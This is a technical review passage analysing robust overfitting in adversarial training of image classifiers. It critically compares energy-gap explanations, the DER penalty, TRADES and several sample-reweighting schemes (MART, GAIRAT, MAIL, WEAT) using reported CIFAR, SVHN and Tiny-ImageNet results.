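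Even without these problems, the comparison would provide little evidence about robust overfitting because it uses only one checkpoint of each model. It can show how the gap relates to a trained network's final robustness, but not how it relates to the amount of robustness the network lost after its peak.

### Does the gap come before the decline?

If the gap caused robust overfitting, we would expect it to start growing no later than test accuracy starts to fall. Mirza and colleagues describe the two changes as simultaneous, but measurements taken once per epoch can't show which of two changes came first if both began within the same epoch. A common cause could also produce both, and the learning rate is an obvious candidate. Their main experiments use a cyclic schedule, and overfitting seems to start once the learning rate is low enough. A low learning rate also lets the network fit its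 training images more closely, which increases the logits and can widen the gap.

The size of the perturbation is another possible common cause of the gap and the decline. Wei and colleagues measured a milder decline at ε = 2/255, and we'd expect a smaller gap there too because the attacked image is closer to the natural one. If the gap and the decline varied together across values of ε, that would therefore be weak evidence that one causes the other.

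The gap may mostly reflect the network's growing confidence on the training images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network abruptly becomes highly confident about some attacked training images when robust overfitting begins. The study sorted attacked images into ten groups by their loss and found that the network was usually also confident about the natural versions of the images it had memorised, even though SAT never trains on natural images. The loss on the natural images was also enough to identify which attacked images had high confidence. This sudden confidence appears at the same stage of training as the energy gap, and both affect images with very low loss.

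But high confidence alone doesn't produce a gap. The same study found that TRADES networks also tend to be confident about both versions of an image, yet the average TRADES gap stayed near zero in Mirza and colleagues' experiments. The gap depends on whether confidence in the natural image has grown faster than confidence in the attacked one, and TRADES, unlike SAT, has a term that keeps the two close. The gap is therefore slightly more specific than a measure of overall confidence, although comparing the logarithms of the two losses would probably give the same information.

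It is also unclear how a gap on training images would harm test images. Lee and Chung examined test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint but not at its last. With both SAT and TRADES, the final network still classified these images correctly without an attack, so it had kept the features it needed to recognise them but lost the margin that protected them. The attack now changes the prediction on these test images but hardly affects it on the low-energy training images that account for most of the energy gap, so the gap and the loss of accuracy concern different images.

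Memorisation could cause both the widening energy gap and robust overfitting. As the network fits the details of individual training images, its logits on those images grow and the gap widens, while the same details distort the decision boundary near other images. If so, the gap is a symptom, and shrinking it would help only if that also made memorisation harder. The timing and location of the gap fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that diverging energies cause the overfitting.

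Even if the energy gap is only a symptom of robust overfitting, it can be useful for monitoring. Tracking ΔE(x) needs no held-out images, and SAT already generates the adversarial images, so the only extra computation is running the network on the natural ones. However, early stopping based on the gap would need a threshold, and the right value would depend on the scale of the logits and the training method. For now, measuring robust accuracy on a small validation set is a more direct way to decide when to stop.

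## Does keeping the two energies close prevent the decline?

To test whether the energy gap causes robust overfitting, we can keep the gap small during training and see whether robust accuracy still falls. Observing the gap alone can't establish causation. Mirza and colleagues argue that TRADES already keeps the gap small as a side effect, and they designed a penalty, the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER), to do so directly.

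### TRADES in terms of energy

Mirza and colleagues (2024) used energies to rewrite the KL divergence that TRADES adds to the natural cross-entropy with weight β. Since log p_k(x) = E(x) − E(x, k), the two images' predictions for class k differ by

log[p_k(x) / p_k(x*)] = [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + [E(x) − E(x*)]

The KL divergence averages this over the classes, using the natural probabilities p_k(x) as weights. E(x) − E(x*) is the same for every class, so the averaging leaves it unchanged:

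KL = Σ_k p_k(x) · [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

The sum is the conditional term, and the rest is the marginal term, which is simply the energy gap ΔE(x). Adding the natural cross-entropy, E(x, y) − E(x), gives the whole loss:

L_TRADES = E(x, y) + (β − 1)E(x) − β · {E(x*) + Σ_k p_k(x) · [E(x, k) − E(x*, k)]}

With β = 1, the separate E(x) term disappears. If the network is also certain of the correct class, the sum reduces to E(x, y) − E(x*, y), and the loss becomes E(x*, y) − E(x*), which is the SAT loss. For other values of β, the loss in this limit is β times the SAT loss, because the natural cross-entropy is zero. TRADES and SAT therefore have nearly the same loss, up to the factor β, on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. SAT produces its largest gaps on these same images, so the limit doesn't explain why the gap would grow under one method and not the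 other.

### Does the KL term align the energies?

Mirza and colleagues argue that TRADES lowers the adversarial energy relative to the energy of the natural image, a reference that SAT lacks. They conclude that TRADES aligns the two energies and so reduces overfitting, but the algebra alone doesn't support this conclusion.

The marginal term can be negative, and making it more negative lowers the divergence if nothing else changes. In SAT, the gap becomes negative as robust overfitting sets in. The marginal term alone would encourage that change, and only the conditional term offsets it.

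The two terms can also cancel exactly. If the network adds a constant c to every logit of the attacked image, the marginal term rises by c, the conditional term falls by c, and the KL divergence stays the same. The divergence can therefore be zero with any energy gap. In practice, weight decay probably keeps the average logit near zero, and in that case identical predictions imply identical energies.

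However, two images can have very similar predictions and very different energies. In the ten-class example from the previous section, PGD lowered the true class's logit from 12 to 8 while the others stayed at zero. The conditional term is 3.9998 and the marginal term is −3.9970, so the divergence is only 0.0027. With β = 6, TRADES adds only 0.016 to the loss, even though the image's energy changed by about 4.

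The cancellation is easier to understand if the average logit is zero for both images. The definitions then give

ΔE(x) = (1/K) · Σ_k log[p_k(x) / p_k(x*)]

KL = Σ_k p_k(x) · log[p_k(x) / p_k(x*)]

Both formulas average the same log ratios. The energy gap weights every class equally, while the divergence weights each class by its predicted probability. In the example, the attack makes each of the nine wrong classes about 54 times as likely. These classes account for almost all of the energy gap but have almost no weight in the divergence.

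Gradients provide a better argument for alignment, although neither paper makes it. Suppose all the wrong classes have equal logits and the attack reduces the true class's lead over them by m. The derivative of the TRADES loss with respect to the natural image's true-class logit is

(1 − p_y) · (β · p_y · m − 1)

The natural cross-entropy pushes this logit up, and the divergence pushes it down. With β = 6 and a confident prediction, the downward push is stronger once m exceeds about 0.17. SAT never trains on the natural image, so it has no equivalent limit. The limit could explain why the TRADES gap stays small, but the factor 1 − p_y makes the push very weak for confident images. It is about 0.001 in the example. All images share the network's weights, so updates from harder images could easily outweigh this push.

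The algebra shows that TRADES discourages different predictions on clean and adversarial inputs, which gives a plausible reason for the energies to stay close. The evidence that they do stay close comes from curves measured in a run where robust accuracy didn't decline.

### Penalising the gap directly

Mirza and colleagues (2025) add DER to the SAT loss:

DER = max( ‖[ΔE(x), ΔE(x, y)]‖ − γ, 0 )

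L = CE(x*, y) + β · DER

The norm is the square root of ΔE(x)² + ΔE(x, y)², so the penalty covers changes in both the marginal and the joint energy. The constant γ sets how large the norm can be without a penalty. Mirza and colleagues use γ = 0.2, so if both energies change by 0.1, the norm is 0.14 and there is no penalty. In the example above, the norm is 5.65 and the penalty is 5.45. The weight β is 6 for CIFAR-10, 3 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 1 for SVHN.

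DER acts mostly on low-energy images because their energies change most under attack, so it needs no separate weight for each example. Mirza and colleagues first train with SAT and add the penalty only in the final epochs, preferably when robust overfitting begins. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide when to add the penalty.

Unlike the gradient of the KL divergence, DER's gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. For a confident image, both energies are close to the negative of the true class's logit, so the norm is about √2 times the change in that logit. With β = 6, DER pushes this logit down on the natural image and up on the attacked one with a gradient of about 8.5 each, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy for a single logit can't exceed 1. Once the attack changes the true class's logit by more than about 0.14, DER is the main influence on a confident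 image.

Unlike the KL divergence, DER responds to a constant added to all the logits. If the network in the example added 4 to every logit of the attacked image, both gaps would almost disappear and the penalty would be zero, but no predicted probability would change. A network could therefore lower the DER penalty without becoming more robust. Comparing the average logits of natural and attacked images would show whether this happens.

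### How much does DER help?

Mirza and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ε = 8/255 for 100 epochs, or 30 on SVHN. The table gives accuracy at the best and last checkpoints. PGD uses 20 steps.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, best to last | PGD, best to last | AutoAttack, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SAT | 82.4% to 85.2% | 49.0% to 47.1% | 45.4% to 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.9% to 83.0% | 52.7% to 52.4% | 49.5% to 49.2% |
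| CIFAR-10 | DER | 82.0% to 82.6% | 55.0% to 55.0% | 47.7% to 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAT | 54.8% to 58.5% | 23.9% to 22.6% | 21.0% to 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.3% to 56.4% | 28.5% to 28.2% | 24.3% to 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DER | 53.9% to 54.5% | 30.5% to 30.2% | 24.5% to 24.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SAT | 48.9% to 51.4% | 20.5% to 19.0% | 16.9% to 16.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 48.3% to 48.2% | 21.7% to 21.5% | 16.9% to 17.0% |
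| Tiny-ImageNet | DER | 46.4% to 46.6% | 25.2% to 24.8% | 18.0% to 17.8% |
| SVHN | SAT | 93.2% at both | 50.5% at both | 44.9% at both |
| SVHN | TRADES | 89.1% at both | 55.5% at both | 48.1% at both |
| SVHN | DER | 90.7% at both | 54.7% at both | 47.3% at both |

DER removed most of the decline under PGD. The drop shrank from 2.0 points to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, from 1.3 to 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 1.5 to 0.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. The SVHN runs don't test whether DER prevents the decline, because even SAT performed best at the end of training.

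But most of DER's advantage over SAT comes from a higher peak in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points higher than SAT's at the best checkpoints and 3.4 points higher at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 3.5 and 3.6 points. Stopping SAT early therefore can't match DER's robustness. However, DER's clean accuracy was 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than SAT's at the end of training.

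DER looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its final lead over SAT was 7.9 points under PGD but 3.4 under AutoAttack. PGD's fixed step size explains little of the difference, since Auto-PGD on cross-entropy gave 54.1% for DER with the same β and γ. Most of the remaining drop, to about 48%, must come from AutoAttack's other attacks. Mirza and colleagues point to targeted attacks, against which TRADES does slightly better. Under AutoAttack, TRADES finished ahead of DER on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but behind it on the other two datasets.

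The paper's other baselines reweight the training loss. The strongest, a version of WEAT, finished with AutoAttack accuracies of 49.9% on CIFAR-10, 24.3% on CIFAR-100, 49.9% on SVHN and 17.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. DER was clearly better only on Tiny-ImageNet.

Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Mirza and colleagues report averages over three seeds with standard deviations below 0.4 points, but the best-checkpoint results for SAT and TRADES on the CIFAR datasets and SVHN are identical to the five-seed averages in their 2024 paper. In that paper, the standard deviation reaches 1.1 points for TRADES on SVHN under AutoAttack.

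### Longer training

SAT declined so little in 100 epochs that preventing the decline was an easy test. Mirza and colleagues therefore also trained with DER for 200 epochs. They reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 and raised β to 8. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.2% under PGD and from 48.4% to 47.6% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 33.0% to 32.7% under PGD and stayed at 26.3% under AutoAttack.

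They compared these drops with those of a distillation method and two versions of DOM, which removes or augments examples that the network has memorised too closely. Those methods lost 2.4 to 3.0 points under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 4.3 on CIFAR-100. MLCAT, another method, targets images with very low loss. The variant they tested hardly declined under PGD on CIFAR-10, finishing at 56.9%, but its final AutoAttack accuracy was only 26.9%.

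The comparison doesn't include SAT, but DER lost 0.8 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, far less than the 5.9 points that Dong and colleagues measured for SAT. Their three best methods, which all soften the training targets, lost about as little as DER and finished about two points higher. The training settings differ, so the ranking is uncertain, but a method clearly doesn't have to target energy to prevent most of the decline.

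DER also works in single-step training, where Mirza and colleagues apply it only to abnormal adversarial examples. Adding it to RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse and gave 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the attack, already avoided the collapse at ε = 8/255, and its AutoAttack accuracy with DER was 44.6%. DER also prevented the collapse of RS-FGSM at ε = 16/255, but PGD accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 29.3% for multi-step SAT.

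### Do other penalties work as well?

Mirza and colleagues tested whether the energy penalty has a special effect by replacing it with either the KL divergence or adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the natural and adversarial logits. They kept the cross-entropy attack.

| Penalty added to SAT | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
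|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% to 47.1% | 45.4% to 44.5% | 23.9% to 22.6% | 21.0% to 20.8% |
| KL divergence | 53.3% to 52.2% | 47.7% to 47.3% | 28.7% to 28.1% | 24.2% to 23.7% |
| Logit pairing | 53.9% to 53.0% | 48.4% to 48.4% | 28.5% to 28.2% | 24.8% to 24.5% |
| DER | 55.0% to 55.0% | 47.7% to 47.9% | 30.5% to 30.2% | 24.5% to 24.4% |

DER has the highest PGD accuracy, but logit pairing is slightly ahead under AutoAttack on both datasets. This doesn't count against the energy explanation, since identical logits also have identical energies. The KL result is harder to reconcile with it, because the divergence places almost no direct penalty on the energy gap of a confident image, yet it raised final AutoAttack accuracy by 2.8 points on each dataset, compared with 3.4 and 3.6 for DER. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the two predictions similar. Measuring the energy gap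 in the KL runs would be a useful test. If the gap remained wide while the decline shrank, a small gap would not be necessary for reducing the decline.

The training attack can matter as much as the penalty. In the 2024 paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, Mirza and colleagues varied only the attack while training with adversarial cross-entropy plus the KL divergence. Attacking the cross-entropy gave 24.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and attacking the divergence gave 24.6%.

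### Is it the gap or the size of the logits?

Shrinking all the logits reduces both DER and the energy gap without changing any predicted class. It also makes predictions less confident. Softened labels can reduce robust overfitting by limiting confidence, and DER might work the same way.

Mirza and colleagues offer some evidence against this. DER brought the energy gap close to zero but left the probabilistic margins of correctly classified images largely unchanged. They infer that a smoother energy matters more than avoiding extreme margins. But once the network is confident, the logits could halve without an obvious change in these margins. With ten classes and the other logits at zero, halving the true-class logit from 12 to 6 lowers the margin only from 0.9999 to 0.976.

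The tests of different settings don't distinguish between the two explanations either. With γ = 0.2, raising β from 4 to 8 increased accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy from 52.9% to 54.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 82.1%. The stronger penalty could have done this by closing the gap between the two energies, by shrinking the logits, or both.

A control experiment would start from the same SAT checkpoint and penalise only the size of the logits, with the weight chosen so that their average size matches that under DER. If this prevented the decline equally well, closing the energy gap would be unnecessary. A second experiment would subtract each image's average logit and divide the result by the typical logit size in the batch before calculating DER. Neither shrinking all the logits nor adding a constant to them would then reduce the penalty. If this version still prevented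 the decline without making the logits smaller, the evidence that the energy gap matters would be much stronger. Both experiments would need to measure robustness with AutoAttack, since PGD appears to overstate DER's benefit.

### Training on generated images as well

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, try to align the energies of natural, adversarial and generated images. Their method, EB-JDAT, extends the joint energy-based model (JEM) to cover attacked images as well as natural images and their labels:

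log p(x, x*, y) = log p(y | x*, x) + log p(x* | x) + log p(x)

The label term is the cross-entropy used for robust classification. For p(x* | x), the method searches near each natural image for a version with higher energy, then trains the network to reduce the energy difference between the two. For p(x), it trains on real and generated images, as JEM does.

Earlier attempts to combine the two kinds of training produced much less robust models. In the new paper's comparison, the version by Zhu and colleagues had 28.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. EB-JDAT, using a Wide ResNet, reached 66.1%, with 90.4% accuracy on clean images. No other method trained without extra images exceeded 55.6% under AutoAttack. (The paper's introduction gives 68.8% for AutoAttack, but its results table lists that as the PGD figure.) On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reached 35.6% under AutoAttack.

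Jiang and colleagues also found that more robust models had a smaller average energy difference between natural and attacked images: 1.46 for SAT, 1.01 for TRADES and 0.89 for EB-JDAT. However, a larger reduction in this difference did not mean a larger gain in robust accuracy. The difference fell by 0.45 from SAT to TRADES while robust accuracy rose by one point, but it fell by only 0.12 from TRADES to EB-JDAT while robust accuracy rose by ten points.

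The robustness figures also need independent confirmation. Jiang and colleagues checked for gradient masking on a version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++, a faster form of JEM. As expected, accuracy fell as they allowed larger perturbations, and attacks with more steps did better than a one-step attack. But FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, left accuracy at 90.5%, so it fooled almost no images. More worryingly, the network was only 39.1% accurate on adversarial images made using a different, SAT-trained network, compared with 64.5% under Auto-PGD with full access to its own gradients. If both attacks used the same perturbation bound, the transfer attack was far stronger, which is a warning sign of masking. TRADES also scored unusually low in the transfer test, at 22.6%, so the test may have used a larger bound or a different measure.

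Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from aligning energies. The JEM++ version reached 63.0% under AutoAttack with only the cross-entropy term. Adding the term for adversarial energy raised this to 64.7%, and adding generated images as well gave 64.6%. The adversarial energy term did make training more stable. The network trained on cross-entropy alone collapsed at epoch 41 of 100, a known problem with energy-based models that differs from the gradual decline in SAT. Jiang and colleagues report one robust accuracy per model under each attack, but not the drop from the best checkpoint to the last, so their results don't show whether aligning all three energies prevents robust overfitting.

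## Which training examples should count for more, and how are the weights set?

DER adds a penalty to the training loss. Reweighting keeps the existing loss but changes how much each image contributes to it:

L = Σ_i w_i · L_i

Here L_i is the loss on image i, or one part of that loss, and w_i is the image's weight. SAT sets every weight to one, but some images still have more influence than others. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y, so an attacked image with p_y = 0.3 produces a gradient 70 times as large as one with p_y = 0.99. Cross-entropy therefore already gives hard images more influence, and most reweighting schemes increase it further. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise, because some experiments suggest that hard images provide much of a network's robustness and others suggest that they cause robust overfitting.

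### Misclassified images

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) is based on an experiment with two training runs. The first run produces a robust network, which identifies the training images it misclassifies. The second starts again from scratch but leaves those images unattacked. Robust test error then rises, whereas it barely changes if the unattacked images are correctly classified ones. MART therefore gives more weight to images that the network finds hard to classify:

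L_MART = BCE(x*, y) + β · [1 − p_y(x)] · KL[ p(x) ‖ p(x*) ]

MART weights only the divergence between the natural and adversarial predictions, by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the true class on the natural image. The weight is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.2. The other term in the loss, boosted cross-entropy (BCE), is the usual cross-entropy plus −log(1 − q), where q is the largest probability of any wrong class on the attacked image. BCE has the same weight for every image, so MART never ignores an easy image completely. The weighting has no warm-up period.

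Despite the method's name, the weight doesn't depend on whether the network misclassifies the image. A correctly classified image with p_y = 0.45 gets a weight of 0.55, almost the same as a misclassified image with p_y = 0.40.

### Images that an attack flips quickly

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) starts from the idea that even a large network has too little capacity for adversarial training, because it has to keep its predictions stable around every image. It should therefore spend that capacity on the images closest to the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates closeness by counting κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, up to a maximum of K. The weight is

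w = ½ · { 1 + tanh[ λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ] }

where λ shifts the whole curve towards larger or smaller weights. GAIRAT rescales the weights to sum to one and applies them to the cross-entropy on attacked images, after a warm-up period with equal weights. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that flips after three steps gets 0.98 before rescaling, one that flips after five gets 0.5, and one that never flips gets 0.00005.

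Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found that the number of PGD steps needed to change a prediction can be a poor measure of how close an example is to the decision boundary. They attacked one image with up to 50 steps of PGD. The loss stopped rising after about 14 steps and the prediction never changed, so the image appeared very robust. But a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size changed the prediction at step 15. With K = 50 and λ = 0, GAIRAT's formula would give this image a weight of 0.00005 under the first attack and 0.98 under the second.

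The count also has very few possible values. With a limit of ten steps, every image that survives the attack gets a count of ten, whether it survives easily or barely. Wang and colleagues found some vulnerable images in this group on CIFAR-10. They suggest that neglecting such images explains why GAIRAT does well against PGD but does worse than SAT against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### The probabilistic margin

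Wang and colleagues' alternative, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), replaces the step count with the probabilistic margin, which can take any value between −1 and 1:

PM = p_y − (largest probability of any other class)

If the network gives the true class 0.6 and its strongest rival 0.4, the margin is 0.2. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −0.2 and the network misclassifies the image. A sigmoid function converts the margin into a weight:

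w = 1 / { 1 + exp[ s · (PM − b) ] }

The constant b sets the margin at which the weight is one half, and s sets how steeply the weight falls as the margin grows. Wang and colleagues call them β and γ, but this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. MAIL then multiplies the weights in each batch by a common factor so that they average one.

These weights apply to the loss on attacked images, and any additional regularisation term keeps its usual weight. MAIL-AT, the version based on SAT, therefore weights the whole loss, while the version based on TRADES weights only part of it. Early in training, the network hasn't learned enough for the margins to be a good guide to which images are vulnerable, so MAIL begins with a burn-in period in which every weight is one. Mirza and colleagues trained the TRADES version for 100 epochs with a burn-in of 75, so the reweighting was active only in the last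 quarter of training, when robust overfitting usually occurs.

Wang and colleagues define the margin in three ways. The first uses the natural image, the second uses the attacked image, and the third is the drop in the true class's probability between the natural image and the attacked image at step κ. They treat a large margin as a sign of safety in all three cases, but under the third definition this is right only when PGD changes the predicted class. A large drop then means that the network was confident to begin with, so the image is fairly safe. If PGD never changes the predicted class, a small drop is the better sign. For example, an image whose true-class probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.99 has a margin of 0.009, and MAIL would give it a high weight as though it were vulnerable. Wang and colleagues mainly tested the first two definitions.

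The sign of the margin may also differ between papers. In Wang and colleagues' (2021) definition, misclassified images have negative margins and get the largest weights. Mirza and colleagues (2025) state that MAIL-AT gives images with negative margins a weight close to zero. The two statements agree only if the 2025 paper reverses the sign, which would also explain why it associates negative margins with low energies. Under that reading, both papers describe a method that gives almost no weight to images the network classifies correctly and confidently, and using the 2025 margin in the 2021 formula would reverse the weighting.

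### Removing images with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, looked for the cause of robust overfitting by comparing training runs that overfit with ones that didn't. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation sizes ε from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at the ε used to train it. With small perturbations, there was no robust overfitting, and most attacked training images had a small loss. With large perturbations, robust accuracy declined, and many attacked training images had a small loss while many others had a large one.

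This left two possible causes. One was the images with a large loss, because they are common only under strong attacks. The other was the images that still have a small loss under a strong attack, because the attack no longer challenges the network. Yu and colleagues tested both by leaving out images in various ranges of loss, with ε = 8/255. To keep training stable, they waited until about epoch 100, just before overfitting begins, to remove large-loss images, and robust accuracy still declined considerably. When they removed small-loss images from the start of training, the decline disappeared. They report similar results with other datasets, network designs and types of perturbation.

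They then split the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, so attacks on some images become too weak to be useful.

The removal is temporary, because the algorithm checks each image's current loss in every batch and returns an image to training as soon as its loss rises above the cut-off. Training therefore never pushes any image's loss far below that value. The experiment is good evidence that fitting images too closely causes the decline, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of easy images is harmful.

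### Raising the loss instead of removing the image

Yu and colleagues preferred not to discard images, since robust learning needs a lot of data. Their method, MLCAT (minimum loss constrained adversarial training), sets a minimum loss, ℓ_min. In each batch, it uses the ordinary loss for images at or above the minimum and applies an adjustment to the others:

L = (1/m) · Σ_i L_i′, where L_i′ = L_i if L_i ≥ ℓ_min, and L_i′ = S(L_i) otherwise

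Here m is the number of images in the batch and S is the adjustment. The method is ordinary adversarial training if S leaves the loss unchanged, and the removal experiment if S always returns zero. Setting the minimum to zero has no effect, while setting it very high adjusts every image and makes the network harder to train. The right value depends on the task and on ε. The general algorithm has no warm-up period.

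Yu and colleagues propose either rescaling the loss or shifting the network's weights to increase the loss on these images, much as adversarial weight perturbation does for the whole batch. But raising an image's loss doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. Suppose rescaling multiplied a loss of 0.1 by 15 to reach a minimum of 1.5. The gradient would also be 15 times as large, and the network would fit the image faster. Shifting the weights works differently, because the network has to classify the image correctly despite the shift.

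DOM (distraction over-memorization) also targets images that the network fits too closely. One version removes images on which the network has become overconfident, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero and all other images a weight of one. Another version applies random changes to these images to make them harder to memorise. Overconfidence is a suitable trigger if, as *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* claims, networks abruptly become confident about some attacked images when robust overfitting begins. An all-or-nothing rule is simple, but it can remove one image and keep another on which the network is almost equally confident.

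### Removing images that are hard to learn

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ran the opposite experiment and removed the hardest images. They measured difficulty by learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly. An image the network gets right in 30 of 200 epochs has a stability of 0.15. The ranking of images was similar across random seeds, training methods and network designs, so they combined rankings from several runs for their main experiments.

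They first split the CIFAR-10 training set into a more stable half and a less stable half, with each class divided equally between them. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on the more stable half had high robust accuracy and almost no robust overfitting, in sharp contrast to one trained on the less stable half. In ordinary training, however, the less stable half gave higher clean accuracy. Images that are very useful in ordinary training can therefore be of little use for robustness.

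They then removed increasing numbers of images, either at random or starting with the least stable, and retrained from scratch each time. With SAT, removing the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. Removing fewer of the least stable CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy slightly, while removing images at random reduced it quickly.

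The least stable images also accounted for most of the decline in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing the least stable images eliminated robust overfitting once about 30% of all images were gone with SAT and 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number at random usually left a clear decline, so the smaller training set can't explain the improvement.

Many of the least stable images look ambiguous, and a small perturbation can make them hard even for people to identify. Dong, Liu and Shang inspected these images and concluded that the images are not simply mislabelled. They suggest that the network forgets robust features while learning these images. Memorisation would explain the result equally well, since a network that has already fitted clear images gains little from memorising their details.

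### Removing images by energy

Mirza and colleagues (2024) adapted the MART experiment to test whether energy matters more than misclassification. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with SAT and used it to choose four groups of training images. For each group, they then trained a new network without those images and measured its robust accuracy under PGD.

| Images removed | Number | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
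|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 3,317 | Lower | Higher |
| Correctly classified, chosen at random | 3,317 | Little change | Little change |
| Correctly classified, highest energies | 6,500 | Lower | Higher |
| Lowest energies | 6,500 | Little change | Little change |

Since removing high-energy images reduced robust accuracy even when the network had classified them correctly, Mirza and colleagues conclude that misclassified images matter because of their energy. (One figure caption describes the images as left unattacked, but the dataset sizes in the appendix show that they were missing from training altogether.)

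The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that misclassification may have an effect of its own. The effect of 3,317 misclassified images was similar to that of 6,500 high-energy ones, so each misclassified image seems to have mattered about twice as much. Higher energy can't explain this difference, because the misclassified images had an average energy of −4.34, while the high-energy images were all above −3.87. Comparing groups matched in both size and energy could test this conclusion.

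The measured effect of removing images also depends on the attack. Dong, Liu and Shang found that networks trained on all the images often had higher PGD accuracy than networks trained without the least stable ones, but under AutoAttack the difference disappeared or reversed. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank as they removed unstable images, but not when they removed images at random. They suspect that images close to the decision boundary distort the loss around them and make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. High-energy images tend to be hard, so some of the robust accuracy that Mirza and colleagues lost by removing them may have existed only under PGD. Repeating their experiment with AutoAttack would show whether it did.

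Mirza and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a network trained on attacks against only some classes became more robust on the others, with a larger gain when the attacked classes were harder. The 2024 paper finds that classes with high error rates also have higher average energies, and infers that high-energy classes are more useful to attack. But energy, error rate and prediction entropy all rise together across the ten classes, so we can't tell from this pattern which of them matters.

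### Weighting by marginal energy

WEAT (Weighted Energy Adversarial Training) gives high-energy images more weight:

w = 1 / log[ 1 + exp(|E(x)|) ]

The weight multiplies the whole loss, both the cross-entropy and the divergence. One version, WEAT-NAT, uses the TRADES loss, which computes cross-entropy on the natural image. The other, WEAT-ADV, computes it on the attacked image instead. Both generate their attacks by maximising the divergence. The table gives the weight at four energies on CIFAR-10.

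| E(x) | Significance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2.30 | Highest possible energy if the logits average zero | 0.42 |
| −3.87 | Threshold for the high-energy images above | 0.26 |
| −7.57 | Average over the training images | 0.13 |
| −11.48 | Threshold for the low-energy images above | 0.09 |

WEAT's weight is almost exactly 1/|E(x)| except near the top of this range. It changes slowly compared with MART's weight, although Mirza and colleagues describe it as decaying very fast. Between energies of −7.57 and −11.48, WEAT's weight falls by about a third, while MART's falls by a factor of 77 if the logits average zero and all the wrong classes are equally likely.

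The highest possible weight also depends on the number of classes, K. The limit of −log K on the energy caps the weight at 0.22 for CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for Tiny-ImageNet. Without normalisation, WEAT therefore shrinks the total loss by different amounts on different datasets. The 2025 paper normalises the weights to avoid this.

WEAT treats the weight as a constant when it calculates gradients. Otherwise, the network could reduce its loss by making its logits larger, which lowers the energy and hence the weight. For example, lowering an image's energy from −9 to −18 would halve its weighted loss even if the unweighted loss stayed the same.

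The weights apply from the start of training, with no burn-in period. Mirza and colleagues justify this by noting that the energy doesn't depend on the label, but the gentle slope of the weight function is probably a better reason. When training begins, the logits are close to zero and all the weights are near 0.42. After one epoch of SAT, energies between about −4 and −2 would give weights between 0.25 and 0.47. A poor early estimate of an image's difficulty therefore can't change that image's influence very much. In MAIL, a steep slope could turn an equally poor estimate into a weight close to zero.

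### An easy image and a hard image

Two invented images show how much the schemes differ. For the easy image, the true class has a logit of 9 and the nine other classes each have −1. PGD changes these values to 7.2 and −0.8. For the hard image, the true class has a logit of 2.4, one rival has 1.6 and the eight other classes each have −0.5. PGD swaps the logits of the true class and the rival, so the network misclassifies the attacked image. In the table, MAIL uses the adversarial margin, with b = 0 and two illustrative slopes.

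| Quantity | Easy image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability, natural | 0.9996 | 0.53 |
| True-class probability, attacked | 0.997 | 0.24 |
| Margin, attacked | 0.997 | −0.29 |
| E(x) | −9.0 | −3.0 |
| MART weight | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| MAIL weight, s = 2 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| MAIL weight, s = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.95 |
| WEAT weight | 0.11 | 0.32 |

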